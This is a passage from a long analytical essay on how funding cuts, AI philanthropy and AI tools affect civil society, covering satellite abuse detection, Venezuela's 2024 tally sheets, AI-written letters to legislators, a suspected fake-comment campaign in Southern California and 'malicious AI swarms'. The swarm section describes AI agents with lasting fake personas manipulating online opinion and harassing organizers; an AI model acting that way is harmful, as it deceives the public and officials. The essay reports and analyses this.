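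The government told Human Rights Watch that by June 2026 it had received 222 grant applications, approved 177 and rejected 10. One of the rejected grants, from the British embassy, was for monitoring the 2025 local elections. But the 35 applications still under review accounted for about 40 percent of the money requested, and were on average nearly four times as large as the approved ones. Delaying a large grant for a year can do as much harm as refusing it. The figures also leave out groups that never applied because they expected to be rejected.

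When Georgia restricted foreign funding for NGOs, it set up a state agency to offer grants instead. In September 2026 the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, announced that the agency, then less than two years old, would close by the end of the year, according to The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026). He called an NGO "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign interference.

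### Civic space and the aid cuts

*Civic space* is people's legal and practical freedom to associate, assemble and speak on public matters. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, rates it in 198 countries and territories as open, narrowed, obstructed, repressed or closed. CIVICUS's *In Numbers* lists the December 2025 ratings, in which 83 countries with 73 percent of the world's people were repressed or closed and only 39 countries were open. In 2020, 67 countries were repressed or closed, according to Inter Press Service.

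The share of people living in open or narrowed countries fell by 7.5 percentage points in a year, to 7.2 percent. Nearly all of the drop comes from the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Argentina, which together have about 600 million people and all moved to "obstructed". Downgrading a few large countries by one step can halve the global figure. The ratings are also judgments by an alliance with a stake in the subject. The direction seems right, but the percentages exaggerate how suddenly life changed for most of those people.

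Funding has shrunk at the same time. President Trump froze most US foreign aid in January 2025, and by March his administration had canceled about 83 percent of the programs of USAID, the main US aid agency. EU SEE's *1 in 3 civil society groups say funding cuts have threatened their survival* (2026) reports a survey of 195 organizations in 68 countries, mostly in Africa. More than half had lost at least a quarter of their budget since early 2025, 34 percent said cuts threatened their survival, and almost half said they could do less advocacy. American funding fell from their sixth most common source to the last of eleven.

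Poelen (2026), in *New global survey*, adds that the questionnaire went to nearly 1,000 member organizations, so only about a fifth replied. Groups in trouble may have been keener to answer, which would make the results look too bad, but groups that had already closed couldn't answer, which would have the opposite effect.

The groups with the most varied funding reported the worst disruption, which is the most useful finding for thinking about AI. Having several funders protects a group if one of them gets angry. But if all five of its donors cut their giving by 30 percent, the group loses the same share of its donations as if its only donor had done so. A general fall in wages would similarly reduce dues, small gifts and church collections at the same time.

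European public money may not fill the gap. The EU's member states are considering cutting AgoraEU, a planned 2028–2034 fund for culture, media and civil society, from €8.6 billion to €6 billion. Civil Society Europe (2026) reports that more than 900 organizations signed a letter opposing the cut, which would save about 0.2 percent of the EU's budget.

### Fortunes made from AI

Philanthropic money from AI companies and their founders is growing quickly. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A $130 billion fund that spent 5 percent a year, roughly the legal minimum for private foundations in the United States, would spend $6.5 billion annually, enough to cover the entire budgets of about 1,800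 unions like the one in the example.

Funding from a foundation that holds shares in an AI company creates a conflict of interest. The foundation loses money if a group it funds persuades parliament to restrict that company, and the group's staff would know this without being told.

AI companies can also pressure groups they don't fund. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, asking about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a group with three employees, whatever the company's reason for sending it.

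The AI industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, about as much as the example union collects in dues over 35 years. The committee opposes most state regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Because AI money supported both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 midterms, a politician or advocacy group could play one donor off against the other. On questions where the companies agree, such as how heavily to tax them, there may be no rival donor.

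### Whether large donors tame the groups they fund

The best statistical evidence concerns American corporations. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economist Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues compared corporate foundations' gifts with the comments companies and nonprofits send to federal regulators about proposed rules. Shortly after receiving a gift, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Companies may partly be choosing groups that were about to agree with them anyway, but a regulator who thinks the nonprofit is independent is misled either way.

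Donors can also change what a group works on without changing its opinions. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that in the 1920s the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, drew the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, away from its campaign against lynching and toward education. The NAACP badly needed money, and the fund had firm ideas about priorities. The schools litigation that followed eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but the NAACP's members had not chosen the change in direction.

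A donor's influence can be hard to establish even when people suspect it. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, dismissed Barry Lynn, the head of its team on monopolies, weeks after he praised a European fine against Google. Google and the family foundation of its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. New America denied that Google had any part in the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct. Lynn's team set up its own institute with other donors' money and continued its work.

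### Donors who keep groups alive

Lynn's new institute is also evidence for a more hopeful view, that rich people can sustain groups that someone powerful wants to deprive of money. Some large donors attach very few conditions. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large block of Amazon shares in her divorce, had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025, mostly in single gifts that recipients could spend as they liked and that left her no later payments to withhold.

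Funding from wealthy donors works much better where the state can't reach the donor. Dmitry Zimin, a Russian telecoms millionaire, funded science and education through his Dynasty Foundation. In 2015 the government declared it a foreign agent because he kept his own money abroad, and he closed it. Turkey arrested the philanthropist Osman Kavala in 2017 and later sentenced him to life in prison. George Soros was safe from Hungary's government because he lived in the United States, and his money kept the Central European University going in Vienna after that government forced most of its teaching out of Budapest.

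People who get rich from AI would be more vulnerable to government pressure than Soros. Their companies need governments for contracts, export permission and electricity, so a ruler could threaten the business to stop the donations. They would be less useful to independent groups if they had made a deal with the ruler than if the two had fallen out. Paying a union's lawyers also wouldn't restore its members' power to strike.

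### Public money that the government doesn't direct

Since the late 1990s, Hungarian taxpayers have been able to assign 1 percent of their income tax to an organization they choose. The state pays, but officials don't pick the recipients. Italy has a similar scheme, in which a cancer research charity regularly comes first, so a controversial group would probably receive little. This funding also falls when taxable wages fall, which is when unions would need it.

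Equal vouchers would avoid that last problem. Seattle gives its residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates in city elections, and the media scholars Robert McChesney and John Nichols proposed a $200 voucher for news organizations. If every adult had $50 a year to assign to any independent organization, an unemployed person would have as much say over this funding as a banker. The union in the example could fill its gap with 33,600 of these vouchers, though it would still need supporters well beyond its own members. Sham groups would certainly form to collect vouchers from people who weren't paying attention.

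Somebody also has to decide which organizations qualify, which is a harder problem. In May 2025 Hungary's ruling party introduced a bill that would have let the government list groups as threats to the country's sovereignty and stripped listed groups of their 1 percent donations. The party postponed the vote after protests. The state could also see from voucher records who supports which organization, unless the scheme kept those records secret, like ballots.

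Members could instead build up assets of their own while they still have wages. The example union would need $42 million to produce $1.68 million a year at a 4 percent return. Raising that over ten years would take $35 a month from each of its 10,000 original members, ignoring investment returns, on top of dues of $30. Few members would agree to that to guard against a danger they can't see yet. Large unions are better placed. The United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its strike fund when it struck the Detroit carmakers in 2023.

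A government can freeze an endowment, as Georgia's government did with much smaller sums. Leaders paid from investment income also have less reason to care whether members stay, so a union that builds an endowment would be wise to let members vote on how to spend it.

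## AI as a tool for watching and resisting governments

An organization that loses a third of its income may not have to cut its work by a third if AI can take over some of it. Human rights groups spend much of their time looking through pictures, reading testimony, matching names and answering messages, and few have ever had enough staff for these tasks. Optimistically, AI could let twenty people watch a government as closely as two hundred could before.

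The best evidence for this view is about finding and counting abuses, which is mostly analysis. AI has so far done less to help groups that need people to trust each other and act together.

### Finding attacks from space

Investigators can rarely reach a war zone like Sudan's Darfur region in time to see an attack, but commercial satellites photograph it almost every day. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) presents software that compares pictures of the same place before and after a reported attack. The software divides each picture into tiles a little under 100 meters across and describes each tile with 128 numbers. If a tile's numbers change a lot, the area it shows may have burned. The software learned from satellite pictures of floods, fires and other disasters, so nobody had to label examples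 from Sudan first.

In the village of Sarafaya, 80 percent of the tiles the software flagged had burned, and it caught 83 percent of the burned tiles. In the city of El Fasher, those figures were 62 and 66 percent. Marks from older fires caused some of the false alarms. Atwal and colleagues tested the software on only five known attacks, all followed by clear skies, so it would probably do worse in routine use. It is accurate enough to show an analyst where to look first, but a court would need stronger evidence.

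In good conditions the results could arrive within 24 to 30 hours. An earlier satellite study of Darfur, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes, could date the burning of a village to within about two weeks at best. Faster software would save little more time, because the satellite company takes 18 to 20 of the 24 to 30 hours to deliver the picture. Better software also can't recover details that a picture doesn't show. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) reports that satellite and drone images taken after disasters led to different damage ratings for 29 percent of buildings.

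### Checking, storing and counting

A video of soldiers shooting at a crowd may be real but five years old, or from another country. Checking this takes time, and investigators with a large archive have little time for each video. One person working full time would need about 17 years just to watch a million two-minute videos. Mnemonic, a Berlin nonprofit that preserves millions of photos, videos and posts from the war in Syria, has worked with a project called VFRAME on software that searches the videos for cluster munitions. People check what the software finds, so they can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two. Missing a video is a worse error, because nobody may ever look at it.

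AI has also destroyed evidence. In 2017 YouTube's software for detecting extremist content removed many thousands of videos documenting the Syrian war. Groups therefore keep their own copies, and they can compute a *hash* of each one, a number that changes if any part of the file is altered. A group that publishes the hash on the day a video arrives can later show that nobody has changed the file since, though not that the video was genuine.

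AI has been especially useful for counting the dead and disappeared. In 2022 Colombia's truth commission, the country's special peace court and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American nonprofit, combined more than 100 databases of victims. They used machine learning to recognize when two records described the same person. They counted 450,664 people killed in the armed conflict between 1985 and 2018, and estimated the true total might be as high as 800,000.

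The overlap between lists of the dead makes it possible to estimate how many deaths nobody recorded. Suppose a church lists 600 dead and a union lists 500, with 300 names on both. The union's list contains half of the church's names. If the two lists are independent, the union's list should also contain about half of all the dead, which puts the total at about 1,000. The lists together name 800 people, so about 200 are missing from both.

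The estimate is sensitive to mistakes in matching. If the software recognized only 200 of the 300 shared names, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Both groups might also have missed the same remote villages, in which case the lists would not be independent and the true number would be higher than the estimate. But few groups could compare millions of records without software.

### Informing the public and coordinating members

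After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the police arrested journalists, and reporting on camera became dangerous. In August a group of Venezuelan news outlets began publishing video reports read by two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana. Journalists still gathered and checked the news but did not have to appear on screen. There seems to be no good measure of how many people the videos reached or influenced.

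The evidence on coordination is less encouraging. Reiber and colleagues interviewed 17 American workers about the chat apps their unions use. The apps are now essential for workers who don't share a workplace, but they create security problems, produce too many messages, and make it hard to build trust. Earlier digital tools also had disappointing results. The online "virtual branches" that UNISON, a large British union, built in 2008 made little difference to how many members took part.

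AI could help with the flood of messages, and perhaps with disagreements. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that an AI system had drafted group statements for thousands of British participants who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. A union could use such a system to find a demand that most of its members support.

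Agreeing on a statement is much easier than joining a strike, though. Reiber and colleagues distinguish mobilizing (getting supporters to act) from organizing (building relationships with people who would otherwise stay out). AI seems better suited to mobilizing. A worker is more likely to risk her job if a colleague she has known for years will be standing next to her. Member chats that pass through an AI service can also leave another record that a government can demand.

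### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's opposition documented a rights violation unusually well in the July 2024 presidential election. President Nicolás Maduro's government had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so a retired ambassador, Edmundo González, ran in her place. The opposition expected the electoral council to announce a false result and spent months preparing to disprove it.

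Venezuelans vote on about 30,000 electronic machines. When the polls close, each machine prints a sheet with its totals and a QR code, and the poll workers and party representatives sign the sheet. By law, every party's representative may take a copy. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* reports that the opposition trained 90,000 representatives, about three for every machine, to get their copy before the machine sent its results to the electoral council. They learned the rules so they could argue with officials who tried to keep them out. Officials still kept them out in some places, but many representatives stayed until after 11 p.m.

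According to the Miami Herald, local teams had witnesses at the machines, lookouts outside and monitors who took the sheets away for scanning. Representatives also scanned the QR codes with an app, which gave the campaign the totals immediately. Where it was unsafe to travel to a scanner, volunteers collected the sheets by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat.

Shortly after midnight the council declared that Maduro had won by 51.2 percent to 44.2. It never published results from individual machines, which it blamed on a cyberattack. The opposition put its scans on a website where voters could look up the sheet from their own machine.

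The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) gives the best account of the evidence. The website had sheets from 24,533 of 30,026 machines, which showed González winning by 67 percent to 30, a lead of 3,915,001 votes. The machines with missing sheets had only 3,576,544 registered voters, so González would still have won by more than 338,000 votes if every one of them had voted for Maduro. The center also compared the opposition's typed figures with the photographed sheets for 100 randomly chosen machines and found no errors. That makes an overall error rate above about 3 percent unlikely, and reversing the result would take far larger errors.

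AI had almost no part in collecting the sheets, but software helped outsiders check them. PBS reported that the Associated Press extracted data from 96 percent of the scans; the rest were too poor to read. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) describes how fact-checkers searched 25,073 scans with Pinpoint, an AI-based Google tool, and found that the published sheets matched the results that officials and witnesses read out in 50 videos. AI could now do this checking within hours, but someone would still have to be at each machine to demand a copy.

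The government kept power anyway. The electoral council canceled three audits that could have tested its result, and the Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory without publishing any figures. The military command stayed loyal to him. The police detained more than 2,000 people in the days after the vote, including poll workers. Publishing the tally sheets may have added to the danger, because the images showed poll workers' names, identity numbers and signatures, according to MOE, a Colombian election observation group (*Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024*, 2024). González fled to Spain in September, and Machado went into hiding.

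Maduro lost power only in January 2026, when US forces captured him and took him to New York to face drug charges. Machado had dedicated her Nobel Peace Prize to President Trump (Fortune, 2026), but his administration chose to work with Delcy Rodríguez, a longtime Maduro ally. According to *Aftermath of US intervention*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), the structure of Maduro's authoritarian government remained in place under her. Rodríguez was supposed to serve for 90 days, but she was still in office when Machado returned in October, and no election was scheduled (ABC News, *Venezuela opposition leader Machado returns after months in exile*, 2026). Days later, Rodríguez promised a vote under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026).

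More than two years after the opposition proved that González had won, he has never taken office.

### Whether exposure changes what governments do

Venezuela is one case, and its government had already decided to ignore the result. Research on many countries finds that exposure has mixed effects. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied the public condemnation of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Condemned governments often improved some political rights but continued or increased killings and torture. Matthew Krain, who looked only at genocides and mass political killings, found that they became less severe after international publicity. In both studies, the worst governments attract the most attention, which can make exposure look useless or harmful when it isn't.

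Brazil provides a cleaner test because its federal government once chose by lottery which municipalities to audit for corruption. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that an audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent, and attributed this mostly to officials' fear of legal punishment. So exposure can change behavior when a prosecutor is ready to act on it, but a human rights group that finds the same misconduct usually has no power to prosecute.

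Satellite monitoring has had mixed results too. In 2007 Amnesty International launched a website that let the public monitor 12 threatened villages in Darfur. By March 2009 attackers had at least partly destroyed several of them, according to Amnesty International USA's *Darfur*. These villages were at high risk from the start, so we can't tell whether the monitoring discouraged other attacks. Amnesty International (2021) judged that a similar project in Chad had helped end forced evictions. Amnesty may have been generous in assessing its own work, but a government clearing a slum probably has less at stake than one fighting a war, and may find it easier to stop.

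Early warning didn't help in El Fasher, Sudan. The director of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab told Democracy Now! (2025) that the lab had privately warned the UN Security Council in the summer of 2023 that civilians would die in large numbers if the city fell. The lab then documented the siege for almost a year and a half (Sudan Tribune, *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher*, 2025). The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, took the city in October 2025. Over the next month, the lab found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, and 38 percent of them were no longer visible by late November (JURIST, *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher*, 2025).

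Evidence of abuses may still be useful many years later. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader, of crimes committed in Darfur more than twenty years earlier. AI could make more such trials possible by helping to preserve records, but the prospect of a trial twenty years later probably deters few commanders.

### Fabricated evidence

Governments and their opponents can now produce convincing fake videos at little cost. One exposed fake can damage an honest group's reputation for years. In 2023 Amnesty International illustrated a report on police violence in Colombia with AI-generated pictures of protesters. It labeled the pictures as AI-generated and said it had wanted to protect real protesters from retaliation, but withdrew them after critics said they would undermine trust in genuine evidence.

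Fakes also help officials dismiss real evidence. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal "fake" gained some support when people read about the scandal, but not when they watched it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so real video may be easier to dismiss today.

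Maduro's government claimed that the opposition had forged its tally sheets. The Carter Center found this implausible, partly because the photographs varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of volunteers with different phones. AI could now imitate that variety. The originals gave better protection because they were on the council's security paper, with signatures and codes from its machines, and voters had filmed officials reading out the same totals. A forger would have to make all of these agree. Groups that collect several independent records at the time of an event will be in a much stronger position than those that rely on one dramatic video.

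### Who gets the better tools

Governments have access to much more data than opposition groups do. They can order a phone company to hand over its records, and they already hold identity databases and tax files. After Venezuela's 2024 election, Maduro urged people to report protesters through an app designed for complaints about public services. An opposition group has only what people give it, what it can buy and what the government publishes.

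Small groups gain most from AI when they already have material, such as the Syrian videos or the Colombian lists, but lack the time to go through it. AI may save money for a ministry with 5,000 analysts, but it lets a group with three do work it could not do before. The cheap legal work that AI makes possible helps small groups in the same way.

Relying on AI also makes these groups dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. The order wasn't aimed at civil society, and a group could have used other models. But the Venezuelan opposition had only a day or two to collect and publish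 its vote totals before the official result took hold. A group that relied on one model for a similar operation could miss its chance during a much shorter interruption.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this risk considerably because no company or government can withdraw a copy that a group already has. The best of them are some months behind the leading models, which hardly matters for transcribing interviews or matching names. They also let a group keep its members' messages on its own computers. However, the police can download the same models. Most of the best ones also come from Chinese companies and may avoid subjects sensitive in China, so a Uyghur or Tibetan group would need to test them carefully or retrain them.

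A downloaded AI model cannot supply new satellite pictures. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free ones, but Atwal and colleagues note that these often come five to ten days apart and miss short-lived fires. Sharper daily pictures come from a few companies that governments can influence. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures supplied through a US government program.

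### More people acting together, with little more to threaten

In the earlier inequality, AI mainly raises p, the chance that enough people respond together, partly by helping to make violations public. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains that an event many people see at once coordinates them much better than facts each person learns alone, because everyone also knows that the others have seen it. Each Venezuelan voter could have known the result at one polling place, but the website showed all of them the national total and let them know that their neighbors could see it too. Fearon's regular elections would give citizens the same kind of shared signal.

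The rise in p may be smaller than it looks. Governments may respond with more preventive repression, as in Dragu and Lupu's model, and officials may ignore messages they suspect AI wrote.

AI does much less to raise L, the loss that people can impose. Good evidence can raise L if it persuades foreign governments to impose sanctions, a court to convict, or voters to turn against the ruler in an election he has to respect. It could also persuade soldiers that they would be defending a fraud. All of these depend on someone else who has power and is willing to use it. If there is no one like that, and automation has already cut L below the government's gain, a higher p can't protect the right.

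AI therefore seems most valuable to groups that already have leverage but can't agree on when to use it. If ports still need dockworkers, a union that learns within hours that the police have raided its offices in six cities can stop the ports the next morning.

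## Advocacy groups run by AI without members

Someone with enough money could now set up an advocacy group with no members. AI agents would read the bills, write the press releases, draft the lawsuits and ask for donations. A few human directors would sign whatever the law requires a person to sign. Keeping Pace, a newsletter about technology in legislatures, reports that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents in their dealings with Congress. A group run entirely this way could do useful work, but it would lack most of what makes a government hesitate to attack a union or a church.

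### What members supply

| What members supply | What AI can do instead |
|---|---|
| Votes | Only try to persuade people who have votes |
| Work inside the group, such as research and writing | Most of it |
| Work that the state needs and that members can withhold | Nothing, since the group's agents don't run the ports |
| Bodies in the street | Nothing |
| Dues | Cut the group's costs and look for donors |
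| Legitimacy as the voice of real people | Very little |
| Standing, the right to bring a case to court | Little in the United States, more in some other countries |

AI can do much of the work that members do for an advocacy group, but it can exert very little of the pressure that members can put on a government. A government also risks little by destroying a group without members. If the police close a union of 10,000 people, each of them loses something and may be angry about it, whereas closing a group run by AI may upset only its funder and directors.

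American associations were moving away from active membership long before AI. Civic life once centered on local chapters that met regularly. Skocpol (2003), in *Diminished Democracy*, describes how professionals came to run most new nonprofit groups, lobbying Congress or delivering services to clients. The American Prospect's *Associations Without Members* describes people who now send a check and otherwise leave the cause to the staff. According to Washington Monthly, liberals did much to cause this shift in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the Ford Foundation and other rich philanthropies paid for advocacy groups and public-interest lawyers. Sociologists have since questioned how far such groups displaced the older associations.

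The professional groups won major victories, especially on civil rights for Black Americans and women, so a group can have influence without a mass membership. But they won many of those victories in courts that the government obeyed. They also gave big donors more say, and AI would probably give donors even more. Human staff can quit or tell a newspaper what the funder asked for. With AI agents in those jobs, the funder would face less resistance inside the group.

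### What a thousand letters tell a legislator

A *costly signal* is an action that persuades because people who don't mean it wouldn't go to the trouble. Letters to politicians used to work this way. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that many of her voters care strongly about a bill. She then receives a thousand letters that each took an hour to write. She estimates that she would get that many 60 percent of the time if many voters cared strongly, but only 3 percent of the time if they didn't. The letters are 20 times as likely in the first case, so she multiplies her odds by 20, which gives 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent.

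Suppose anyone can produce a thousand different letters for a few dollars. A legislator might then expect to receive them 80 percent of the time if voters cared about an issue and 70 percent of the time if they didn't, because one lobbyist could have sent them all. If she had put the chance that voters cared at 20 percent, the letters would multiply the odds by only 8/7 and raise her estimate to 22 percent.

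She can't tell whether a thousand people really spent an hour each, so she would reach the same 22 percent if they had. AI-written letters therefore help a group without members only until officials realize how little effort they take. After that, they hurt everyone who writes sincerely. Groups with members can at least switch to signals that AI can't send, such as filling a hearing room on a weekday morning.

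### An experiment on state legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as genuine, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

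*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human emails and 15.4 percent of the AI ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one reply per 50 emails. The rates were virtually the same on gun control and health care. AI emails received fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by at most about 4 percentage points. Some emails contained clues that they were fake, such as a "single father" named Rebecca or a lack of local detail. Some legislators also said their districts were so small that they could identify a fake by the sender's name.

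A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office can answer a letter without anyone changing a vote. Even real letters may matter less than their writers hope. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* cites investigations that found little sign of congressional offices having a coherent way to use constituents' views in policy decisions. The experiment also sent each legislator only four or five emails, so it did not test the effect of a flood of them.

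The result is also six years old. Today's models would seldom describe Rebecca as a father, so AI letters would probably do at least as well as human ones if officials still read them as trustingly as they did in 2020, but officials have become more suspicious since then.

### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

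Matt Klink, a consultant, took credit for the campaign. He had hired CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not say who had paid for the campaign, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

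Agency staff became suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the comment.

The evidence of forgery is serious but limited. Even if the five were a random sample, a result of three out of five would fit a true share of unauthorized comments anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people, so about 4 percent of them would have had to agree to send a message, which is possible. He also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI that personalizes messages. If he is right about the AI, ordinary software was already enough to make public comments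 unreliable.

Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board had other reasons for caution. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and some of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting spoke against them because of the cost. The margin was two votes, so the emails could have changed the outcome, but nobody can show that they did.

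Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they hadn't sent the comments submitted under their names.

### Coordinated AI personas

Fake public comments used to be easy to catch because many shared the same wording. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6 percent were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. A single student had used a script to submit about seven million comments, and a language model could have worded each of them differently.

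AI could also give each supposed writer a history. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, and need little human supervision. A swarm might join a town's online groups months before a dispute and chat about schools and football before complaining about the union. Readers tend to trust a view that many separate people seem to hold. A swarm could also harass an organizer with thousands of different messages until she gave up public life.

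Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection. They point out that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts. AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns but doesn't guarantee an audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

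Defenses against swarms could harm real organizations. Detection software looks for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, as union members' accounts do when the union asks them to email parliament on the same afternoon. A government that wanted to ignore the union could cite the software's warning.

### Officials who stop listening

Some officials have begun to discount messages written by AI. In *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe, an elected representative, complains that he needs hours to answer a 2,500-word rebuttal that AI can write in thirty seconds. He still reads his email, but won't treat machine-written manifestos as genuine contact with constituents. He asks people to write in their own words, however rough.

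That is a reasonable way for a busy person to protect his time, but he has to guess which messages are machine-written, and polished prose is a poor clue. A cleaner who writes English as a second language may need AI to make her complaint clear, and anyone can ask AI for a letter with spelling mistakes.

In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that easy digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff. Neblo also presented a survey of 1,001 American adults, in which more than 40 percent of those who had not contacted their representatives already thought members of Congress did not care about their concerns. If officials respond to AI by reading even fewer messages, those people will have more reason not to contact them.

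### Who may bring a case to court

A group that can't persuade a legislator might sue instead, but American law makes this hard without members. Federal courts hear a case only from someone whom the defendant has actually harmed or is about to harm. In a 1977 case about apple growers, the Supreme Court let an association sue on its members' behalf if three conditions hold:

1. At least one member could have sued alone.
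2. The case fits the association's purpose.
3. The members don't need to take part individually.

To sue, a group needs an injured member or an injury of its own, such as the seizure of its bank account. Caring about an issue is not enough. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, against a ski resort planned for a California valley, because the group had not claimed that its members used the valley. In 2024 the Court held that a group can't create its own injury by spending money to oppose a policy. An AI-run group without members could therefore study a surveillance program for a year and still have no right to challenge it in court.

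Members may not need much control over the group, though. When Students for Fair Admissions challenged Harvard's use of race in admissions, Harvard argued that the group's members had too little control over it. In 2023 the Supreme Court said it would not examine how a group runs itself if the group has real, identified members and represents them in good faith. A group run by AI might therefore satisfy American courts if it had a few injured members who had knowingly joined.

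Other countries have looser rules on who can go to court. Since the early 1980s, India's Supreme Court has let public-spirited people bring cases for those too poor or powerless to bring their own. South Africa's constitution lets anyone acting in the public interest go to court over a violation of its Bill of Rights. Sweden once required an environmental group to have 2,000 members before it could appeal certain decisions. After the EU's top court rejected that rule in 2009, Sweden lowered the number to 100 and let groups with fewer members qualify by showing public support in some other way.

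### Whether AI can own property or sue

An AI system generally can't hold property or sue in its own name, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form that would come close to giving AI these powers. Their "A-corp" would have human owners but AI managers, and it could own assets, sign contracts and go to court. A digital certificate would show which actions were the company's, so any harm could be traced to its owners. The proposal is about accountability rather than advocacy. Existing law would be an obstacle, since Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

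An advocacy group hardly needs the new legal form, because many US states allow a nonprofit corporation to have directors but no members. Three directors could already use such a corporation to hold a bank account and file lawsuits while approving nearly everything their AI suggested, though they would remain legally responsible for the corporation. Neither arrangement solves the problem of standing, because a group with the right to appear in court must still show an injury.

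### Influence without members

The group's most promising approach is to find people who do have standing and pay for their cases. The investor Peter Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on lawsuits against the media company Gawker. In one of them, the wrestler Hulk Hogan won a $140 million verdict in 2016 that drove Gawker into bankruptcy. Thiel needed only one person with a strong claim to do this without any members. AI could search court records for thousands of people whom a government had treated unlawfully and prepare their cases cheaply. As the Gawker example shows, though, this kind of power belongs to whoever can fund the lawsuits.

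An AI-run group could also submit expert comments on proposed rules. A US federal agency must respond to significant comments on a rule it proposes, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores them. A single comment identifying an error in the agency's cost estimate can therefore have more effect than 20,000 messages that merely oppose the rule. AI may be very good at finding such errors, and an argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. The group could investigate officials too, but they would face consequences only if a court, a newspaper or voters acted on its findings.

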